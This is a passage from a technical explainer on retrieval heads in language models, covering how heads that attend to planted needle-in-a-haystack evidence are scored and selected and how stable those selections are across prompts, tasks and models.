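# Finding attention heads that track planted evidence, and whether the same heads turn up across prompts, tasks and models

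## Attention heads and planted evidence

Retrieval heads are attention heads in a language model that pick out, from a long input, the words that answer a question. Attention heads are small units that work in parallel in each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models. To find retrieval heads, researchers insert a fact at a known place in a long text, ask the model about it, and measure how strongly each head responds to the inserted words. Wu, Wang and colleagues named these heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) and found some in every long-context model they examined.

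Other researchers have since built on them. *DySCO* (2026) uses a set of such heads to rescale attention while a model writes its answer, and *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) tries to improve long-context models by optimising the heads. Both uses assume that heads that score high on one batch of prompts will also matter on the next. How far that holds across prompts, tasks and models has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on what "the same heads" means.

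### What a head computes

A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The main parts of each layer, its attention heads and a feed-forward network, update these vectors. The feed-forward network processes each token separately, so only the attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, set out the computation. From each token's vector a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token *t* with the key of every token *j* up to and including *t*, by taking their dot product, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. A function called the softmax turns the results into weights:

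$$a_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in a query or key. The weights are positive and sum to one. The head multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by one more matrix. The model then adds the result to the current token's vector. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. The smaller models that Wu and colleagues studied have about a thousand heads in total.

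The weights sum to one, so a head that gives more weight to one passage must give less to the rest. The attention mass on a set of tokens, such as those of an inserted sentence, is the sum of their weights. In a text of 20,000 tokens, a head that spread its weight evenly would place a mass of 0.001 on a 20-token sentence. A mass of 0.05 on that sentence is small in absolute terms but fifty times the even share.

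### Reading and writing

Attention weights measure how much a head reads from each token, but not what information it passes on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that these are two separate parts of a head's computation. The query and key matrices determine the weights, and the value and output matrices determine what a token contributes once it has received weight. Two heads could both put 0.8 of their attention on the word "sandwich", but one might make "sandwich" more likely as the next word while the other passes on only that the word is a noun.

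Attention mass can mislead in other ways too. A token with a small value vector contributes little even when it gets a lot of weight, so Elhage and colleagues preferred to plot each weight multiplied by the size of the value vector. Heads in later layers also read vectors to which earlier heads have added information from other positions. The position of the inserted sentence may therefore hold other information as well, and an earlier head may have copied the sentence's content to another position, where a later head can read it without putting any weight on the sentence.

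### The needle in the haystack

Researchers can easily record attention weights in any model whose internals are open, but it is harder to know which weights should be high. In an ordinary document, several passages may bear on a question, and the model may be able to answer from its training anyway. Planted evidence addresses both problems. The researcher chooses its position, and the model is unlikely to be able to supply an invented or irrelevant fact from its training.

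Gregory Kamradt ran the best-known version, the needle-in-a-haystack test, in November 2023. According to *Needle In A Haystack*, the code's page on the Python software index PyPI, the tester puts a random statement (the needle) into a long text (the haystack), asks the model to retrieve it, and repeats this with different needle depths and text lengths. According to Anthropic's December 2023 blog post *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, the haystack consisted of Paul Graham's essays about startups, and the needle was a recommendation for visitors to San Francisco to "eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day". The question was "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?" A model can still suggest many other activities without the needle. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the model suggested visiting the Golden Gate Bridge after they switched off its retrieval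 heads.

Wu and colleagues used three such sets of question, needle and haystack in their search. They tested each set at 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, with ten depths at each length, for a total of about 600 tests per model. They also inspected the model's output by hand to check that it could not answer from memory. This check matters because the San Francisco sentence has been public since 2023 and could well be in a newer model's training data.

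A model can find the needle and still answer the test question wrongly. Claude 2.1 at first scored 27%. Anthropic raised this to 98% by starting the model's reply with a sentence that introduced the most relevant sentence in the context. Anthropic attributed the low score to training against unsupported claims, which it said had made the model reluctant to answer from a sentence that was out of place. When Anthropic asked about a line that was originally in Graham's essays, Claude 2.1 answered correctly wherever the line appeared in the input.

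The needle's oddness is also a problem for studying heads. A head that scores high on the sandwich sentence might be responding to the sentence's relevance to the question, or only to how out of place it is among essays on startups. One safeguard, used in the method DySCO adopts, is to score heads on realistic tasks where the relevant passage is known.

The basic retrieval test has become easy for models. The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) records near-perfect retrieval up to 128,000 tokens. This isn't a problem for finding heads, because researchers need runs in which the model retrieves the fact.

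### The attention sink

A head's attention weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text matches its query, and most of the surplus goes to the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named this pattern the attention sink and measured it on 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each. In all but the two lowest layers, the average share of the last token's attention that went to the first token was often more than half. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) mentions shares of 20 to 50% even when the first token is a meaningless start marker.

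Elhage and colleagues noticed in 2021 that some heads use the first token as a resting position. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) explains why weight placed there has little effect. The first token's key and value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens, but its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries. The token therefore attracts a lot of weight, but its small value vector adds almost nothing to the head's output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) concludes that this sink controls how strongly a head passes on what it reads elsewhere. A head with 0.9 of its weight on the first token passes on the rest at a tenth of full strength.

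The sink forms at the first token partly because every later token can attend to it, while it can attend to nothing before itself, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains. In the experiments of *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), models trained without a start marker still formed a slightly weaker sink at the first token, but models trained with the marker always in first place lost their sink when the researchers left it out. Whether a prompt begins with a start marker can therefore shift the attention weights throughout a model, so anyone who compares scores between two experiments should check whether each used one.

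Researchers disagree about what the sink is for. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two readings, that the sink is a null position for heads with nothing to attend to, or that the model stores information there and retrieves it later. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work that finds structured, global information in the sink. If the second reading is right, heads that attend to the first token are sometimes retrieving information. The sink is also hard to remove. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a trial that added a separate, learnable sink, but the first token still absorbed attention in several heads.

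The sink makes low attention scores harder to interpret. A head with 0.90 of its attention on the first token and 0.08 on the needle scores low, yet it puts four fifths of its remaining attention on the needle. Wu and colleagues also saw the sink in failures: when a model invented an answer instead of retrieving the needle, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token. This is consistent with the heads having found nothing, but the correlation doesn't show whether their behaviour caused the wrong answer.

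### Ablation and activation patching

To test whether a head causes a behavior, researchers change the head's output. Ablation removes the head's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts, and leaves the rest of the model running. If the model then fails at something it could do before, the head contributed to that ability.

Activation patching keeps the head in place but replaces its output with its output from another run, for example one in which the planted sentence recommended a museum. If the model's answer changes from the sandwich to the museum, the head's output carried the answer. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between ablation, which removes a component, and patching, which does not.

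### From CopyNet to retrieval heads

The search for copying mechanisms in language models began with ones that engineers had built in deliberately. *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2016) introduced CopyNet, a pre-transformer network with one mode for generating words and another for copying them directly from the source text.

Transformers learn to copy without a built-in mechanism for it. Elhage and colleagues found what they called induction heads in small attention-only models with two layers. These heads continue repeated patterns. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. This requires a head in the first layer that adds information about the previous token to each token's representation. The induction head, in the second layer, can then find a token whose predecessor matches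 the current one, attend to it, and copy it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this into a test that works on larger models. They showed a model a repeated sequence of random tokens and counted a head as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and also raised that token's probability. Drawing on 34 models and more than 50,000 head ablations, they argued that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from its input. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, and mainly correlational for large ones.

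A later experiment suggests that nearly all heads do a little copying, not just a few specialised ones. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues (2023) removed heads one at a time, starting with those that scored lowest on copying. The model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first removals.

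Starting from CopyNet and induction heads, Wu and colleagues asked whether some heads copy conditionally, that is, copy whatever text the question requires. Unlike an induction head, which needs a repeated pattern, a retrieval head has to find "eat a sandwich" from a question that mentions neither eating nor sandwiches. Wu and colleagues counted a head as a retrieval head if, on average, it copied at least a tenth of the needle's tokens into the answer, and between 3% and 6% of heads met this threshold. Other groups have since used other criteria, so "retrieval heads" can refer to different sets of heads in different papers. DySCO, for example, uses query-focused heads, which qualify by the attention mass between the question and the relevant text, whether or not they copy any of it.

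### Four meanings of "stable"

Wu and colleagues call retrieval heads universal, meaning that every long-context model they tested has some. DySCO repeats the term. Whether the heads are stable is a separate issue that involves four questions.

The narrowest question is whether the same head numbers recur, with layer 16, head 19, for example, on both lists. This can be asked about two measurements of one model, or about a model and a further-trained version of it. It has no clear meaning for models that were trained separately. As Elhage and colleagues point out, a layer adds up the outputs of its heads. The order of a sum doesn't matter, so shuffling the heads within a layer, along with their matrices, changes their numbers but not the model's behavior.

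A second question is whether heads keep the same ranking across models. Wu and colleagues report that head scores correlate above 0.8 between a base model and its variants, but below 0.1 between model families. Even when the correlation over all heads is high, heads near the cut-off can still cross it, which changes the selection. The low correlation is hard to interpret because, if the comparison matches heads by position, it would be low even for two models with equivalent heads in different positions.

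Heads can also be compared by function, meaning what they read and what they write. Two model families can both have heads that find the evidence and pass on the answer, even if none of the head numbers match. Within one model, the same head can do different things on different prompts. In a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, Wu and colleagues found 12 heads that responded to the needle in every context they tried, while weaker heads responded only to fragments such as "in Dolores Park".

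Last, the same tasks may fail when researchers remove the selected heads. This is a claim about behaviour, and it neither implies the other claims nor follows from them. Two models may use different heads for the same ability, and the same heads may matter less in one model because other heads can perform the same function. Wu and colleagues ran their question-answering and reasoning tests on only one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, so those results compare tasks but not models.

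## How a head is scored

To compare sets of retrieval heads, researchers first score each head with one of several formulas. All of the formulas use the model's attention weights as it processes a prompt with planted evidence. Some count the words that a head appears to copy. Others add up the attention from the question to the evidence, or compare attention to the evidence with attention to the other passages in the prompt. The same head can rank first under one formula and last under another.

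### Counting copied tokens

Wu and colleagues score a head by how often it attends to the very word that the model is writing. The model answers the question by greedy decoding, which means that it always outputs the most probable token. At each step the researchers check two conditions for every head:

- The token that the model writes occurs in the needle.
- The token with the head's largest attention weight lies inside the needle and matches the token that the model writes.

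If both hold, the head has copied the token. With *k* for the needle's tokens and *g<sub>h</sub>* for the set of tokens that head *h* copied, the score is

$$\text{copying score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

When the model writes "Dolores" from the needle about Dolores Park, a head gets credit for copying that token if its largest attention weight is on "Dolores" in the needle. A head whose largest weight is on "Park" gets no credit for this step, even though it attends to the right sentence. A largest weight of 0.05 counts as much as one of 0.9. A head that keeps most of its attention on the first token (the attention sink) therefore scores zero, wherever the rest of its attention goes.

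Common words are a little easier to copy than rare ones because they are more likely to repeat. For example, "a" occurs twice in "eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day", and the conditions accept either position. The formula treats the copied tokens as a set, which leaves open whether a repeated word counts once or twice, so anyone who reimplements the score has to decide.

A head's final score is its average over the about 600 needle tests that Wu and colleagues ran on each model. They report that the average settles after a few samples. This suggests that the score depends little on which text lengths and needle depths are sampled, but the tests contain only three needles, so it is weak evidence about how the head would score with a fourth.

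Heads with the same average score can also behave differently. A head that copies the whole needle in one test out of five scores 0.2, and so does a head that copies a fifth of the needle every time. Wu and colleagues distinguish them by activation frequency, the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token. It would be 0.2 for the first head and 1 for the second. In Yi-6B-200K, 36 heads had an activation frequency of 1.

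Between 45% and 73% of the heads in each model had a copying score of exactly zero. The score can't rank these heads against each other, which matters when correlating scores over all heads instead of comparing only the top-scoring heads from two lists.

The bigger limitation is that the model has to reproduce the needle's wording. If it answers "have lunch in a park", hardly any token can count, even if some head found the right sentence. If it answers wrongly, nearly every head scores zero on that test, which lowers all their averages together. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, object that requiring strict copying may miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it.

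### Adding up attention from the question

Zhang and colleagues proposed a score that needs no answer at all, the query-focused retrieval score or QRscore. The prompt contains a set of documents followed by a question, and the researcher knows which documents are relevant (the gold documents). The model processes the prompt once. For each token of the question, the researcher adds up a head's attention weights on all tokens of the gold documents, then averages these sums over the question's tokens:

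$$\text{QRscore}_h = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t \in q}\;\sum_{j \in G} a^{h}_{t,j}$$

Here *q* is the set of question tokens, *G* the set of tokens in the gold documents, and *a* the attention weight of head *h* from token *t* to token *j*. If a question's four tokens placed masses of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.30 on the gold document, the head's score for that example would be 0.10. The head's overall score is the average over all examples. The needle test fits the same formula, with the needle as the only gold document.

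The score requires only labels for the relevant documents, so researchers can compute it on ordinary question-answering data. Zhang and colleagues used 70 questions from LongMemEval, which tests how well chat assistants remember earlier conversations. In other experiments, they used 128 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. They argue that natural distractors make it easier to find heads that distinguish relevant from irrelevant text.

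QRscore differs from the copying score in both formula and data, so the researchers separated the two effects by also computing QRscore on the same kind of needle data as the copying score. They took the top 16 heads from each ranking and used the heads' attention to re-rank documents from BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks. They measured nDCG@10, which is highest when the relevant documents come first among the top ten. In Llama-3.1-8B, the copying heads scored 43.4 points, the QRscore heads from needle data 46.8, and the QRscore heads from Natural Questions 47.5, so most of the gain came from the formula. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the three figures were 27.4, 30.9 and 31.9.

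This comparison favours QRscore, though, because the re-ranker orders documents by the attention they receive from the question, which is also what QRscore uses to select heads. The copying heads might have done better on a test in which the model had to quote a passage.

The two scores pick out mostly different heads. Zhang and colleagues found that the top 32 heads of Llama-3.1-8B by each score had only 8 in common. Two random sets of 32 from the model's 1,024 heads would share one on average, so the lists are clearly related. Some of the difference between them comes from the data.

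A high attention mass doesn't always mean that a head has recognised the answer. In *ReAttn*, Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026) find that attention often overemphasises phrases that resemble the question's wording, which ranks irrelevant documents with similar words too high, and that it concentrates on a small number of tokens in a few documents. Both matter for the San Francisco needle. A head that merely links "San Francisco" in the question to "San Francisco" in the needle would get full credit from QRscore, because the formula counts attention to the whole sentence, not just to the part that answers the question. It is harder for such a head to get a high copying score, because it has to attend to "sandwich" as the model writes "sandwich".

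### Comparing the evidence with distractors

QRscore has no term for the other documents, so distractors lower it only by taking attention that could have gone to the gold document. A head can score well while putting even more attention on a distractor.

Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads Improve Attention-Based Re-Ranking*, built a score, called CoRe, that depends on the comparison. For each document they compute the attention mass from the question, exactly as in QRscore. They then pass the masses through a softmax and take the gold document's share:

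$$\text{CoRe}(h) = \frac{e^{m^{+}/T}}{e^{m^{+}/T} + \sum_i e^{m^{-}_i/T}}$$

In this formula, *m⁺* is the head's attention mass on the gold document, and each *m⁻* is its mass on one of the irrelevant documents. The score rises when the gold document gets more attention and falls when any irrelevant document does. For a single example, ranking heads by CoRe is the same as ranking them by a standard contrastive loss, a training objective that teaches a model to tell a correct match from incorrect ones.

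The temperature *T* controls how much small differences in mass affect the score. With a very small *T*, the score is close to 1 if the gold document has the largest mass and close to 0 if it doesn't, so the average over many prompts is roughly the share of prompts in which the gold document ranks first. With a large *T*, the score rises almost in proportion to the gap between the gold document's mass and the average mass of all the documents.

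Tran and colleagues tuned the temperature separately for each model, to 0.001 for Mistral 7B and 0.1 for Llama-3.1 8B. Many of Mistral's heads attended strongly to both the gold document and the distractors. When the gold document has 0.01 more attention mass than a distractor, its term is about 1.1 times as large as the distractor's at a temperature of 0.1, and about 22,000 times as large at 0.001. Only four of Mistral's top eight heads stayed the same across the three temperatures they tried.

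They describe Llama's heads as consistent across temperatures, but their results suggest at least one change. On Quora, a benchmark for finding duplicate questions, Llama's re-ranking score was 82.3 at a temperature of 0.1 and 74.5 at the two lower temperatures. The temperature isn't used in the re-ranking itself, so the selected heads must have differed. Reports of CoRe heads should therefore include the temperature used to select them.

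The choice of distractors matters as much as the formula. Tran and colleagues used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, each with one gold passage and 49 hard negatives, which are irrelevant passages that a search model ranked in its top 100 results. They discarded any passage that the search model scored as closer to the question than the gold passage, because it might contain the answer. They put the gold passage in each of the first five positions in the list of 50, which made 5,000 prompts per model. These positions cover much less of the input than the ten depths that Wu and colleagues used. The procedure took less than an hour on one H100 GPU.

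Tran and colleagues also prove that QRscore can give the worse of two heads the higher score, because the head with more attention on the gold document may have even more on a distractor. The proof is simple and shows only that such a pair of heads can exist. Their results on Quora suggest that this happens in practice. With Mistral 7B, the top eight QRscore heads ranked documents worse than all the heads together (71.4 against 81.2), while the top eight CoRe heads did better (85.1). Quora has many near-duplicates, so it is hard for a score that ignores distractors.

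A score can also include distractors by using only the order of the documents. Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2026), in *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking*, rank the documents by each head's attention and score the head by the nDCG of that ranking. They call the selected heads QRHeads and cite Zhang and colleagues for the method. Zhang and colleagues use the same name, but the formula they give for selecting heads averages attention mass and does not rank the documents.

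### Three heads compared

Three invented heads show how much the scores can differ. Suppose a model is about to write "sandwich" and each head has the attention weights below at that position. For simplicity, the example has one distractor and uses the same weights for the question's tokens.

| Head | Mass on needle | Mass on distractor | Largest single weight | Needle minus distractor | CoRe at *T* = 0.1 | Token copied? |
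|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.02 | first token (0.60) | 0.18 | 0.86 | no |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | in the distractor | −0.05 | 0.38 | no |
| C | 0.12 | 0.01 | "sandwich" in the needle (0.12) | 0.11 | 0.75 | yes |

Ranked by attention mass on the needle, the heads are B, A, C. B comes first even though it attends more to the distractor than to the needle. Subtracting the distractor's mass changes the order to A, C, B. CoRe gives the same order, because with one distractor it depends only on this difference. The copying score is zero for A and B at this step, because A's largest weight is on the first token and B's is in the distractor. Only C has a nonzero score, although it attends least to the needle.

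Other variants of the score rank the heads differently again. Dividing the needle's mass by the combined mass of needle and distractor puts C narrowly first at 0.92, followed by A at 0.91 and B at 0.46. Leaving out the first token and rescaling the other weights to sum to one would give A a needle mass of 0.50 and B at most 0.46, so A would overtake B.

These orders are all valid. The copying score suits finding heads that reproduce a passage word for word, and a contrastive score suits finding heads that can tell a relevant document from a similar one. Head B might find everything on a topic, which a model could well need even if the head doesn't identify the answer. All of these scores use only attention weights, so they leave out what each head writes into the model.

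### Reading from the question or from the answer

QRscore and CoRe use attention from the question's tokens, while the copying score uses attention at the positions where the model writes its answer. It is also possible to measure mass during the answer. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LongCrafter*, define an Evidence Attention Mass for each head:

$$\text{EAM}_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\;\sum_{j \in E_t} a^{h}_{t,j}$$

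The average is over the *n* tokens the model generates, and *E<sub>t</sub>* contains the evidence tokens visible at step *t*. The calculation is the same as for QRscore, except that it uses attention from different tokens.

Reading from the question takes less compute, because the model only has to process the prompt. It also gives a score whether or not the model would have answered correctly. But it works only if the question comes after the evidence, because a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. If the question came first, its tokens couldn't attend to the evidence and every head would score zero. Karypis and colleagues place the question last for this reason.

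Averaging a head's attention over the question tokens can hide how much it varies from token to token. In "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?", the first few tokens contain almost no information about what to look for, so a head might attend to the needle only from the last token, with a mass of 0.60. If the question had 12 tokens, that head would score 0.05, the same as a head that puts 0.05 on the needle from every token.

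Averaging over the answer has a similar problem. An opening such as "Based on the text you provided" adds several tokens that need no evidence, which lowers the mean, while long quotations raise it. Yuan and colleagues averaged their measure over all heads to compare models trained on different data, and found the highest evidence mass in models trained on their own dataset. The answers in that dataset quote the evidence word for word at each reasoning step, so the trained models may spend more of each answer quoting. This could raise the average even if the heads were no better at finding evidence. The copying score avoids this problem because it divides by the length of the needle, not of the answer.

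Some evidence suggests that both stages matter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, switched off selected heads in a vision-language model, either only while it wrote its answer or also while it processed the prompt. Performance fell much further in the second case, so some of the retrieval must happen before the model starts its answer. A score that uses only generated tokens will miss heads that retrieve at that earlier stage.

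### The length of the evidence

The sum of a head's attention over the evidence tokens grows with the number of those tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly over the text, a 40-token needle gets twice as much attention as a 20-token one, although the head isn't tracking the evidence in either case.

Dividing by the length of the evidence removes this effect, but it gives a head that finds the one useful word a lower score when the evidence is longer. Suppose a head puts 0.12 of its attention on the word "sandwich" and none on the rest of the evidence. The sum is 0.12 whether the evidence has 20 tokens or 40, but the average per token falls from 0.006 to 0.003. Summing is therefore better for heads that pick out single words, though averaging is better for comparing a head's attention with the even share.

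Within a single prompt, summing and averaging attention over the needle's tokens rank the heads the same way, because every head is scored on the same needle. The choice matters when the researcher combines prompts. QRscore sums over all tokens in all gold documents before it averages over examples, so examples with longer or more numerous gold documents can influence the final ranking more. Length also matters in a contrastive score, because a head that spreads its attention evenly gives more mass to a long distractor than to a short gold passage.

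A longer text, by contrast, lowers the needle's even share. In 128,000 tokens, that share is a sixteenth of what it is in 8,000. If a researcher averages raw masses over both lengths, the short prompts may dominate the result. Reporting scores by text length, or dividing each mass by the needle's even share, would make this visible.

### Subtracting an empty question

Some heads attend to a passage whatever the question is. The passage may stand at a favoured position, or contain a token that attracts attention in any context. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, introduced a correction for this in a method called in-context re-ranking, which orders documents by the attention they receive from the question, summed over all heads. They run the prompt a second time with "N/A" in place of the question and subtract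 the result:

$$\text{calibrated score} = \text{score with the question} - \text{score with "N/A"}$$

The same subtraction works for a single head. Suppose Head A's mass of 0.20 on the needle falls only to 0.15 when the question is "N/A", while B's falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and C's from 0.12 to 0.01. The calibrated scores are then 0.05, 0.20 and 0.11, and A drops from second place to last because most of its attention to the needle did not depend on the question. The subtraction helps when a needle is out of place in its haystack, as the sandwich sentence is, because the sentence is just as odd when the question isn't about San Francisco.

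Calibration also removes part of the length effect, but scores still depend on needle length when a head responds to the question. If a head spreads its attention evenly in both runs, the difference is zero for a needle of any length. But if the question adds 0.001 to the weight of every needle token, a 20-token needle gains 0.02 and a 40-token needle gains 0.04.

Karypis and colleagues measured how much the subtraction helps. They took 80 questions from each of two search benchmarks, presented the documents in five different orders, and compared the resulting document scores using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Across three models, τ was between 0.18 and 0.29 without the subtraction and between 0.30 and 0.49 with it. The subtraction reduces the effect of document order, but most disagreements remain. These figures describe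 rankings of documents by all heads together, so they don't show directly how much the subtraction steadies a ranking of heads.

The subtraction can also remove the signal researchers want to keep. This happens when the "N/A" prompt still contains information about what is relevant, such as detailed instructions next to the question. Karypis and colleagues tested this on InstructIR, a benchmark in which each question comes with a long description of the user and their needs. With Gemma-3-4B, the ranking score was 0.58 without calibration and 0.28 with it. When they also left the description out of the "N/A" prompt, the score rose to 0.83.

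To see what the standard method had been subtracting, they then set the question to "N/A", put the documents in random order, and ranked them only by the change in attention that the description caused. This ranking scored between 0.62 and 0.78 across three models, against about 0.05 for a prompt without the description. The description alone identified most of the relevant documents because its tokens were among those whose attention the researchers counted. Short instructions shared by all questions did not have this effect, so the usual needle prompt is probably unaffected. If a prompt explains at length what to look for before asking the question, its "N/A" version would need to omit the explanation.

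The choice of empty question seems to matter less. Li and colleagues found that other wordings had little effect on the ranking of heads.

Papers differ in where they apply the correction. Zhang and colleagues describe it for ranking documents with the selected heads, but their formula for selecting the heads doesn't include it. Karypis and colleagues nevertheless describe those heads as selected with calibrated scores. Li and colleagues do calibrate the scores they use to select heads. Anyone trying to reproduce a list of heads needs to know which procedure produced it.

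Calibrated scores can be negative, unlike sums of attention weights. A negative score means the head attends more to the evidence when the question is "N/A" than when it is real. It doesn't mean the head hinders retrieval. Li and colleagues set negative scores to zero before calculating how concentrated the scores were, and found that between 4.4% and 10.2% of heads accounted for half of the positive total. These percentages would change if the negative scores were kept.

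### Evidence in images

A vision-language model converts an image into visual tokens, which take up positions in the input as words do. The copying score has no obvious use for image evidence. If the evidence is a photograph of a lighthouse and the model answers "a lighthouse", the photograph has no text token that could match the word.

Attention mass carries over without difficulty. Li and colleagues mark the evidence as one or more intervals of positions in the input, from *s<sub>i</sub>* to *e<sub>i</sub>*, and use the same sum as QRscore:

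$$S_h = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t \in q}\;\sum_{i}\;\sum_{j=s_i}^{e_i} a^{h}_{t,j}$$

The intervals can cover words, visual tokens or both, and Li and colleagues calculate the score the same way in each case. They then subtract the score for "N/A", calculated with the same images and text.

The researchers applied the score to six models and four tasks. In text retrieval, the needle is a sentence such as "The beacon over the hill is a lighthouse" placed among passages and pictures from web pages. In image retrieval, the needle is a small picture set into a larger one, and the model must match it to one of several candidates. The other two tasks help to interpret the results. In one, they draw the text needle as an image, so the content stays the same while the tokens become visual. In the other, the needle is a complete image, and the model only has to decide whether that image appears in the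 input. Each task used five text lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 20 examples at each of six depths, for 120 tests per task and length.

An image can take up many more positions than a sentence, so a head that spreads its attention evenly would have a higher mass on an image needle than on a text needle. Calibration cancels this difference if the head's attention is equally even in both runs, but not if the question slightly raises attention to every image. Comparing a head's rank among all heads in each task is therefore safer than comparing its raw scores on text and images.

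Evidence also has much less clear boundaries when it is a small picture inside a larger one than when it is a sentence in a text needle. If the interval covers the larger picture, a head gets credit for attending to the background. If it covers only the small picture, the researcher has to work out which visual tokens cover it, and tokens at the edge may contain some of both the small picture and the background.

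## How layers and heads are selected

After ranking a model's heads by score, researchers decide which ones to keep. They can keep every head above a certain score, a fixed number of heads, or enough heads to cover most of the attention on the evidence. They also decide which layers to search, and whether to use one set of heads for all questions or select a new set for each. Two research teams that start from the same scores can therefore end up with different heads.

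### Where to cut the list

Wu and colleagues set a threshold of 0.1 for the copying score, which keeps 3% to 6% of heads, or 31 to 61 in a model with 1,024. With a threshold, the number of heads can differ between models, and a model with no heads that copy returns none. A fixed threshold suits the copying score because 0.1 always means a tenth of the needle's tokens. It suits attention mass less well, because the same threshold would keep fewer heads as the text gets longer.

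Wrong answers lower the copying scores, so using a threshold also makes the set of selected heads depend on how well the model does the task. If a head copies 15% of the needle in correct answers but the model fails half of the tests, the head falls below the threshold, even if its rank hasn't changed.

Zhang and colleagues fix the number of heads instead. They use 16 for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 32 for Llama-3.1-70B, and describe this as roughly 1–2% of heads. For Llama-3.1-8B, 16 heads are 1.6% of the total, but the 70B model has 5,120 heads, so 32 are only 0.6%. They also use different numbers for different purposes. They remove 32 heads from Llama-3.1-8B to see what the model loses, and they compare lists of up to 64, so "the QRHeads" of a model is ambiguous unless the number is given.

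Tran, Li and colleagues (2025) keep eight heads in every model in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, another version of their paper on the CoRe score. When they varied the number on Natural Questions, passage ranking was best with nine heads in Mistral 7B and four in Llama-3.1-8B, and adding lower-ranked heads often made it worse. Using a fixed number makes sets of heads easy to compare because they are all the same size, but it means selecting that many heads whether or not they stand out from the rest.

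How much they stand out affects whether a second measurement would return the same set. Tran and colleagues prove a bound on this. Let Δ be the gap in true average score between the last head kept and the first head dropped, |*H*| the number of heads, and *N* the number of independent examples. The measured top heads are exactly the true top heads with a probability of at least

$$1 - 2|H|\exp\left(-\frac{N\Delta^2}{2}\right)$$

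With 1,024 heads and 1,000 examples, the gap would have to be about 0.15 for this to guarantee a probability of 95%. The reported gaps between the eighth and ninth heads are between 0.0004 and 0.006. Even at 0.006, the guarantee would take about 590,000 examples. The bound is a worst case, so a set may well be stable with far fewer examples, but the proof doesn't show this for such small gaps. When the eighth and ninth heads are nearly tied, either could be selected as the eighth.

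Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, let the distribution of attention determine the number. They showed models one letter per turn and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often, so the evidence was spread over the whole conversation instead of planted in one place. They measured each head's attention mass on the letters at the point where the model answers, and ranked the heads from the largest mass, *m*<sub>(1)</sub>, to the smallest, *m*<sub>(n)</sub>. They then kept the smallest set that held at least 90% of the total:

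$$k^* = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} m_{(i)} \ge 0.9 \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_{(i)}\Big\}$$

In an experiment with repeated games, this gave 15 heads for each Qwen model and 17 for each Gemma model.

The result depends heavily on how many heads are ranked. Suppose 20 heads in a 1,024-head model each put an attention mass of 0.10 on the evidence, and the other 1,004 each put 0.001 there because they spread their attention over everything. The 20 heads hold only two thirds of the total, so the rule would add about 700 of the others to reach 90%. Xue and colleagues ranked heads from only five layers per model, which reduces how much these low-scoring heads add to the total. Subtracting the score for an empty question would also reduce it.

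### Expert Heads

A head can score high on average because it favours a position where the evidence often appears. Wu, Qu and colleagues (*Expert Heads*, 2026) designed their selection to exclude such heads. They took 5,000 training questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require information from two documents, and placed the two gold documents for each question among eight distractors. They moved the gold documents through nine positions, from the start of the list to the end, which made 45,000 prompts for each of three models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

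The selection has three steps:

- In each prompt, a head counts as activated if it gives both gold documents more attention per token than any distractor.
- For each position of the gold documents, the researchers calculate how often the head is activated and how much attention it gives the gold documents when it is. The head passes if it is activated for more than 60% of questions and its attention is in the top 10% of activated heads.
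- A head that passes for at least one position is a sensitive head. A head that passes for all nine is an expert head.

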